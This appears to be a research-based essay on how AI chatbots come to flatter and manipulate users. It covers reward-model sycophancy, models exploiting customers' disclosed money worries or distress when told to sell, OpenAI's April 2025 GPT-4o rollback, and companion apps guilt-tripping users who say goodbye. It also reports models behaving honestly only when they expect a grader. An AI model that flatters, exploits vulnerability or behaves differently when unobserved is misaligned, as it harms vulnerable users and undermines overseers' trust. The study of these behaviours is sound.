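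The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, where the grader scores programs rather than conversations. A chatbot trained on predicted ratings would show the corresponding fault if it pleased the reward model at the user's expense. Meta's repeated farewells were a mild case of this. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model that behaves honestly because it expects a grader to reward honesty may stop when it believes nobody is grading.

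### Targeting vulnerable customers on instruction

A model may also exploit people because a business tells it to sell something. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, without training the models. They put a goal in the hidden instructions that a company gives its customer-service chatbot, and collected 619,600 replies from 15 models in 540 everyday situations.

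They first asked each model to choose between two options 20 times without giving it a goal, and kept the situations in which it clearly preferred one. They then always made promoting the other option the company's goal. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money can take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

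Each customer message came in two versions, one that disclosed a weakness ("Money is extremely tight for me right now") and one that stated the opposite. Jiang and colleagues counted how often replies used this disclosure as a reason or as pressure to accept the company's option. Their measure of targeting is

τ = (rate with goal − rate without goal, vulnerable customers) − (the same difference, other customers)

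As an invented example, if the goal raised the rate from 2% to 30% for customers with money worries and from 2% to 20% for the others, τ would be 28 − 18 = 10 percentage points.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 targeted distress or money worries. In the nine models with openly available weights, τ was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money worries. Models targeted customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who said they knew a lot, and having nobody to talk to made no difference to the rate. When models did exploit that isolation, they most often presented themselves as someone the customer could rely on. Google's Gemini models also invoked the company's authority when the instructions described the goal as company policy, telling the customer about the policy or the managers behind it in 11% to 29% of their replies.

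Behaviour varied among the newest models. In Gemini 3.6 Flash, τ was 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money worries. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. But a good result in one setting may not carry over to others. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that a ranking of leading models by how much they manipulate in one task did not hold in another, and that the most extreme rates appeared only when the instructions explicitly allowed manipulation.

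These results measure willingness to follow an instruction, so they don't show that training on approval caused the targeting. Jiang and colleagues also didn't measure whether customers would take the advice, which would require testing persuasion on real people. But the study shows that widely used models can already recognise a disclosed weakness and use it. In the therapy experiment, a model had to learn through training when to do that and with which users.

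### Simulated users, small models and simple training

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, since real booking tools do not fail every time and a first cigarette seldom makes people rate a chatbot more highly. Their main reply is that only a few real users need to resemble the simulated ones, because 2% was enough. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to convince real people that wrong answers were right. El and Zou also tested their sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This confirms that the gain in appeal carries over to people, but it does not show that people reward the false claims in particular.

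Real ratings are also much scarcer than simulated ones. If a susceptible 2% of users write and react as often as everyone else, then at Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, they would give about 20 hearts across a million messages from all users. That is very little to learn from, but across a billion messages they would give 20,000.

Commercial training is more complicated than the method in the therapy experiment, partly because it includes safeguards. Meta scored safety separately, and the most visible effect of training for hearts was a change of tone, which is much milder than advice on stealing medication. But the safety score still fell, and a change in average tone doesn't show whether a small group of users received different treatment. Safeguards also don't always work. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it was too flattering, and training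 that drew on users' ratings had helped to make it so. Williams and colleagues expect more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective, but this remains untested because their attempt at longer conversations was unsuccessful.

The objection that the models were small applies less to some findings than to others. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour increase after training in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 8 billion in the original model. The side effects were milder in Meta's model, which had 70 billion. The tendency to side with the grader appeared in o3, a far stronger model. It was also greater in versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that another research group had trained in a way that rewarded cheating on coding tests. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on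 a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

The finding about the 2% minority has less support. Williams and colleagues showed it in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and none of the later experiments described here tested whether a stronger model trained on a mixed population of users would learn the same thing. El and Zou's results also come from models of about 8 billion parameters. The newer models in Jiang and colleagues' study did single out vulnerable customers, but only after a company had given them something to sell.

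## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: a model tuned to user feedback

The models in those experiments mostly learned from simulated users. OpenAI used ratings from real users to help train a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It released this version to about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was giving them unearned praise and telling them they were geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). Their New York Times investigation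 drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged impulsive actions.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours.

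### How user ratings outweighed the other signals

OpenAI explained the failure twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second account, published on 2 May, it explained that during reinforcement learning, separate reward signals score whether each reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns to favour.

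The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable reply. OpenAI believed this signal and the update's other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose a user wants to put their savings into the cereal café. Suppose also that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. Each reply's total reward is a weighted average of its two scores.

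| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Training favours honesty until the weight on ratings passes 0.375, and then it favours flattery. After one change that raises the weight by 0.2, training still favours honesty, but after two such changes it favours flattery. OpenAI described a similar problem. Its changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the training data had each looked beneficial on their own, but together they may have made the model more flattering.

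Memory lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. One plausible reason it sometimes does is that a record of a user's opinions and hopes gives the model more to agree with.

GPT-4o had learned from users' preferences before the April update. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI asked ChatGPT users to choose between two replies millions of times a day and trained the model on their choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on it did not improve much on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the model, so engineers kept using the method for later updates. Some employees had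 warned that using it too much could make the model unsafe.

OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but not flattery that makes them fond of the chatbot, because fondness also brings them back.

### Why the update passed its tests

Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested these on small groups of users. The clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

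HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI chose to rely on favourable numbers over the impressions of a few experts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

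The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the formal review never included that discussion. OpenAI does say it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

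None of the tests that the update had to pass before release measured sycophancy. The safety tests among them mostly covered harm by malicious users, and would not have detected a model that praised an ordinary user's bad idea. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test may have measured users' preferences correctly. OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH, but they may not have been typical, and most users may well have liked it. If so, the mistake was to treat liking as a measure of quality. The selection step also worked over a longer period than the training. Thumbs-up ratings reward one reply at a time, whereas choosing the version with the best daily return rate favours whatever brings people back the next day. The simulated population-based training described earlier had the same structure.

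OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

### Return rates and mental health crises

In early 2023 OpenAI hired a measurement company to count how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, said this was controversial because researchers had cared about impressive demonstrations rather than usage. By April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the company.

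Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to it about suicide in March and killed himself in April. The chatbot had sometimes suggested a crisis line, but had also discouraged him from telling his family and given him practical instructions.

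OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and watched return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Altman said that a very small percentage of users in fragile mental states could have serious problems. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI also began searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, and offered alerts to parents.

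### What the reporting can establish about cause

The April update cannot have been the main cause of these crises. HH was in general use for only a few days, whereas Altman had begun receiving strange emails in March from people who thought ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe, and other cases continued through the summer. The wider series of updates is a more plausible cause. After the rollback, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which includes the March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company kept that version partly because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

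The transcripts are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote in each case, but they don't show what would have happened if the person had never used it. We also can't estimate how common such crises are from the 50 cases reporters found. With 800 million weekly users, some people would have a breakdown while using ChatGPT even if it had no effect on them, and reporters will have missed many other cases.

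After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures also lack a comparison with similar people who don't use chatbots, so we can't tell how much of this ChatGPT caused. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

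OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely or distressed may have used it more. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis by Moore and colleagues that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm, though unharmed users might receive many such messages too.

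Comparing people randomly assigned to different versions would give much stronger evidence. OpenAI did this when it A/B tested HH, but it says it measured ratings, preferences and usage patterns. If it had also tracked participants' wellbeing, it might have learned whether the flattering version harmed them, although a small test could easily miss a rare effect.

Some of these questions have reached the courts. PolitiFact reports that seven more parties sued OpenAI in November 2025, after the Raine family's suit in August. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese archive of corporate incidents, says their central allegation is that OpenAI released GPT-4o prematurely, despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. It also lists a suit that eight US states filed on 14 October 2026 over harm to children. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some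 of the families, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, covered in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions. These are allegations by people seeking damages. A trial could reveal complete chat logs and internal test results, but it would decide what happened to particular people, not how often such harm occurs.

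### Attachment to GPT-4o

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users found the new model cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Paying customers protested so strongly that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Altman gave a "heartbreaking" reason for the attachment: some users said nobody had ever supported them before.

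OpenAI was also worried about its competitors. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company gave users a choice of personalities, such as "friendly" and "quirky".

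In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model each day, and OpenAI had used feedback from people who liked it to shape the personality of newer models. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT daily, 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand. The figure may also understate people's attachment, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying customers. Some users panicked and built their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026).

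The protests gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep its models warm, but they are weak evidence that GPT-4o had authority over its users. People may fight to keep a friend whose advice they often ignore. OpenAI also heard from people who wanted GPT-4o for creative work or preferred its style.

### What ChatGPT optimises for now

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published shortly before GPT-5, said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a better proxy for usefulness than time spent, because a quick answer can satisfy someone and still bring them back. But HH did well on daily returns too, so the measure doesn't distinguish usefulness from flattery.

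The same post announced reminders to take breaks and a change to advice on major personal decisions. If someone asks whether to leave their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them weigh the question rather than answer it. The change to advice is one of the few measures aimed directly at users' deference to the chatbot, and it matters more as people use ChatGPT less for work. In *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, Rijo (2026) reports OpenAI data showing that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests and that advice overtook writing.

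Advertising has since given OpenAI another reason to want people to return. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would not influence answers, that the company would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". A commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026) described the last promise as harder to keep than the others.

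The advertisements appear below ChatGPT's answers for adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can pay by view or by click, and OpenAI tells them the click-through rate. An auction chooses the advertisement, weighting each bid by relevance. Suppose one advertiser bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. The second wins, because 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 beats 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. In a simple auction like this, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, here 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 a click. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation.

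ChatGPT combines a model that OpenAI says it optimises for helpfulness with an advertising system that it can optimise for clicks. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026 advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and that most campaigns bid by click or by outcome, such as a purchase. Axios (2026) reports that the company has told investors to expect $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. More than 100,000 advertisers now use the system, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

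OpenAI can show more advertisements when people have more conversations, so it gains from frequent use even if nobody trains the model to prolong a session. Subscriptions create a similar incentive, since people keep paying for a service they return to. OpenAI could answer that flattery would damage the trust that both kinds of income depend on. In August it said that its measures of trust had remained strong, but it gave no figures.

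### How sycophantic leading models are

OpenAI has tried to train against sycophancy directly. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that GPT-5's system card, the safety document published with the model, describes a reward signal for this purpose. But models across the industry still favour the user's side.

In the broadest recent measurement, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading ones of September 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This tendency has shown no significant trend since 2024. Some of the support may be deserved, since a user's first thought is often reasonable.

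In an earlier study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The other members had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these posts.

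### What flattery does to people's judgement

Both teams studied how such replies affect people, and their results differed. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They trusted the flattering version 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were about as likely as the other group to describe their chatbot as objective or fair.

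This experiment compared a flatterer with a critic, so it doesn't show how either compares with having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann included that comparison. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, participants either talked to an AI or went straight to the decision. The ordinary AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't, but it still moved people away from that leaning. The gap between people who had started on opposite sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 experts who forecast the result, 82% expected the gap to grow.

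When the researchers made the AI more flattering, the gap was about the same as with no AI. Participants found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the facts and counterarguments. People seem to like a chatbot that takes their side more than one that condemns them. But they don't seem to want unlimited praise, which fits the public reaction to HH.

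Neither study reproduces the conditions of the reported crises. The decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were mostly impersonal, and the conversations were short. An average can also hide harm to a few people. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for months about a private belief may be much worse at discounting its praise.

### Agreement and deference

The April case passes the first of the three tests, which concerns behaviour, because users of HH came back more often than users of other versions in the A/B test. The size of the difference is not public. The best evidence for changes in belief comes from Cheng and colleagues' experiment, which did not test HH or measure lasting effects. The reported delusions would be far larger changes in belief, but their cause is uncertain.

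Deference is harder to judge because a flattering chatbot mostly follows the user's lead. If a user proposes a café and the chatbot says it has potential, the user has kept their own opinion. A user who welcomes the chatbot's "yes" but would have ignored a "no" is not deferring to it in Raz's sense. Nothing in OpenAI's explanations or the Times investigation suggests that HH was steering people towards a goal of its own. It gave them replies they would rate highly, and they came back, which served OpenAI's aims.

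Flattery could still lead to deference in two ways. Users who trust a chatbot because it agrees with them may also trust it on questions where they have no opinion, especially if they think it is objective. The chatbot may also add claims that the user can't check. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. The hope of having found something important may have been his own, but if he couldn't judge the mathematics himself, he had to trust ChatGPT to believe in the formula.

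*OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (Hill, 2026) reports on what could be a deadlier example, a lawsuit against OpenAI in which a family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged their daughter to stop taking her epilepsy medication before she died in February. If she stopped because the chatbot said it was safe, she accepted its word as enough on a matter that people normally leave to doctors. If she had already decided to stop, it may only have given her the approval she wanted. These cases are hard to tell apart because a flattering chatbot's advice usually matches the user's wishes. To separate them, researchers would have to see whether long-term users of a flattering model follow it when it recommends something they did not already want to do.

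## Companion apps that pressure users not to leave

A flattering chatbot mostly goes along with what its user wants, but some companion apps pressure users to keep talking when they want to stop. Companion apps offer chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) puts Character.ai's active users at 28 million and Replika's at 2.5 million. It also cites a survey in which 72% of 1,060 American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

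### Why the goodbye matters

Companion apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, which all tend to bring in more when people keep talking. Users also benefit from talking, up to a point. A user who says goodbye has had enough, but the company would still gain from a few more minutes. The goodbye also lets the software detect that the user is about to leave while it can still reply.

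In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched real conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, and among the longest the share passed 50%, so the most engaged users were the most likely to signal that they were leaving.

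### How six apps answered

The researchers then audited six widely used apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. They had the language model GPT-4o play the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a scripted goodbye, 200 times per app. The 1,200 "real farewells" mentioned in the paper's abstract are these conversations, in which only the apps' replies were real.

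Two of the researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to be manipulative, along with 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's. The average for the five apps other than Flourish was 37.4%. The abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match these figures. There were six types of manipulation, and some replies contained more than one.

| Type | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
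|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 15.5% |
| Restraint | Role-plays holding the user back | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% |

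These replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship. The audit doesn't show how the apps respond to people who have used them for months.

### What the replies did to people

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to "Jessie", a companion the team had built on GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app, ending in either a neutral reply or one of the same manipulative ones. They then rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

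| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer. The paper reports that messages increased by up to 14 times, a figure that is so large partly because people who got a neutral farewell hardly ever wrote back. The line "before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept people for about 82 extra seconds. An app could repeat the tactic at every goodbye, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would keep working.

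The researchers tested which feelings accounted for the extra engagement and found that curiosity explained the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies, but not the extra time, probably because people wrote back briefly to object. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra engagement. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. The reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15.

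De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of the answers were polite. One participant reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

Some replies posed more risk to the company than others. Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect made people more inclined to quit, to warn others and to say the company deserved to be sued. The fear-of-missing-out reply kept people in the chat longest but had no significant effect on any of these, although participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. According to a later abstract of the research in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to stay on out of curiosity.

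### Whether emotional pressure is coercion

Most of these replies are nudges in the sense used so far. "You're leaving already?" works because people find it awkward to walk away from someone who is still talking. Demanding an answer and ignoring the goodbye work the same way. Hinting at one more thing exploits curiosity. It is also deception, like clickbait, if nothing worth hearing follows. It becomes trading if the companion delivers something the user values.

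A message such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" is deceptive if it makes the user think that the program will suffer. In a role-play, a character may grab the user's arm to stop them from leaving, but the app is only describing coercion, and the user can still close it.

Some of this is still arguably coercion, which includes making an option more painful as well as removing it. Between people, threatening to break down emotionally if someone leaves can be coercive even when that person is physically free to go. De Freitas argues that a companion in apparent distress makes leaving harder in two ways, because the user gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need care. He cites research in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology, though less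 than that of a pet.

The objection is that leaving hurts only the user's feelings, so someone who feels nothing for the companion loses nothing by going. The replies tested in the experiments did not threaten to withdraw any feature or service. Guilt did not explain why participants stayed, although De Freitas and colleagues point out that a single short conversation may be too little to produce it. De Freitas predicts that the pressure will work better on people with a stronger attachment, but nobody has yet tested this on long-term users. For now, the evidence supports the claim that these replies nudge and irritate users, and it remains plausible that they coerce a minority.

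The results are poor evidence of authority. Most of the people who answered said they were leaving. Asking permission would have been a sign of deference, because a reply that forbids the user to leave implies that they need permission. Those who stayed to be polite or to complain were responding to social pressure, which can keep someone in a conversation without making them trust what the companion says.

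### Manipulative patterns in other chatbots

Designers call interfaces that mislead or pressure people "dark patterns". A hard-to-find cancellation button is one example. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to conversation, where it covers manipulative or deceptive strategies, intended or not, that steer users towards beliefs, decisions or behaviour they might not otherwise adopt. The paper sorts these strategies into five categories: shaping beliefs, prolonging use, steering decisions, extracting private information, and hiding where an answer came from or how reliable it is.

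Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one with a dark pattern and one without, in 11 situations. Participants readily objected to false claims of authority, sexual role-play, commercial bias and intrusive questions. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or regarded them as normal chatbot behaviour. People who relied on the AI and doubted their own judgement were especially likely to do so. If that holds more widely, the people most inclined to defer to a chatbot are also the least likely to notice that it is steering them. The sample is far too small to show how common this is.

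Some participants recognised a pattern and liked it anyway, because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. They also disagreed about who was responsible. Some blamed the company or its developers, some the model and some the user.

Older research on websites found a similar difference between blunt and subtle tactics. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups to a dubious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash.

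### Where the tactics came from

The reason the companion apps reply this way is unknown. De Freitas and colleagues list three possibilities: the companies optimised their models for engagement, developers wrote the tactics into the models' instructions, or the behaviour emerged as a side effect of training.

The business model makes it plausible that these apps are optimised for engagement, and the experiments with simulated users showed that training on approval can produce manipulation. But a system trained to keep people talking after a goodbye should favour the fear-of-missing-out reply, which kept people talking longest and did not make them want to quit. In the audit, it made up only 15.5% of the manipulative replies. Emotional neglect was more common, though it produced the fewest extra messages and put people off the app. This is weak evidence against optimisation, since regular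 users may react differently from participants in an experiment, and a company may be maximising something else, such as return visits.

Companions could be imitating fiction when they write replies that restrain the user. These replies read like online role-play, in which writers put a character's actions between asterisks, and language models learn from large amounts of human writing. Character.ai also offers millions of characters written by its users, and someone who creates a possessive boyfriend may be writing the tactic without the company's help. Even then, A/B tests that favour long sessions could preserve behaviour that nobody at the company designed.

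Flourish shows that a companion app does not have to behave like this. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and unlike the other five it sold no premium extras at the time of the audit. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted that it would not use manipulative farewells. But it also differs from most of the others in offering one wellness companion instead of a cast of characters. A single app can't show which of these differences mattered, though the companies' instructions and training data would help settle this.

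### Loneliness, attachment and dependence

Companions can also help people. De Freitas reviews experiments, some of them his own, in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger and more than watching YouTube. The relief recurred each day for a week but did not build up. In a six-week trial, students who received a wellness companion reported better wellbeing than those who did not. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said, without being asked, that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

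The benefits look smaller when the comparison group also has something to do. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days they found no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. De Freitas notes that the word games were more habit-forming. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new students in which only texting another student reduced loneliness. Talking to a supportive chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. De Freitas says the students who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

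*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial most relevant to dependence. The researchers adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal or colder and more formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

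At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The gap in attachment grew over the month. People with a warm version felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended. Across all versions, 23% of participants showed signs of wanting the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

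Kirk and colleagues also measured reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI, acting on its advice and using its information. Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the warm versions, although people did not find them more helpful. The effect is small and the measure covers more than deference, but the result suggests that warmth can make people rely slightly more on an AI's advice without the advice seeming any better. Talking about personal problems instead of politics raised reliance more, by 8.6 points.

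People's first impressions overstated how much they would like a warm AI a month later, so companies that trained chatbots on ratings of single conversations would favour warmth too strongly. People found a moderately warm version most attractive and liked the warmest one less.

Studies of ordinary use cover longer periods but can't establish causes as well. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those still heavily engaged tended to spend less time with other people in person and to have lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier wellbeing, but the links were weak. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so people may have turned to the app because they were already isolated or unhappy.

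Folk and Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults four times in a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Folk told 404 Media that chatbot use and loneliness had a reciprocal relationship, which suggests a feedback loop, but warned that other changes in people's lives could explain both. The purpose of use may matter too. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used chatbots for companionship tended to be less lonely, but among these users, those who were more emotionally dependent tended to be lonelier. The survey was taken only once, so it can't show which came first.

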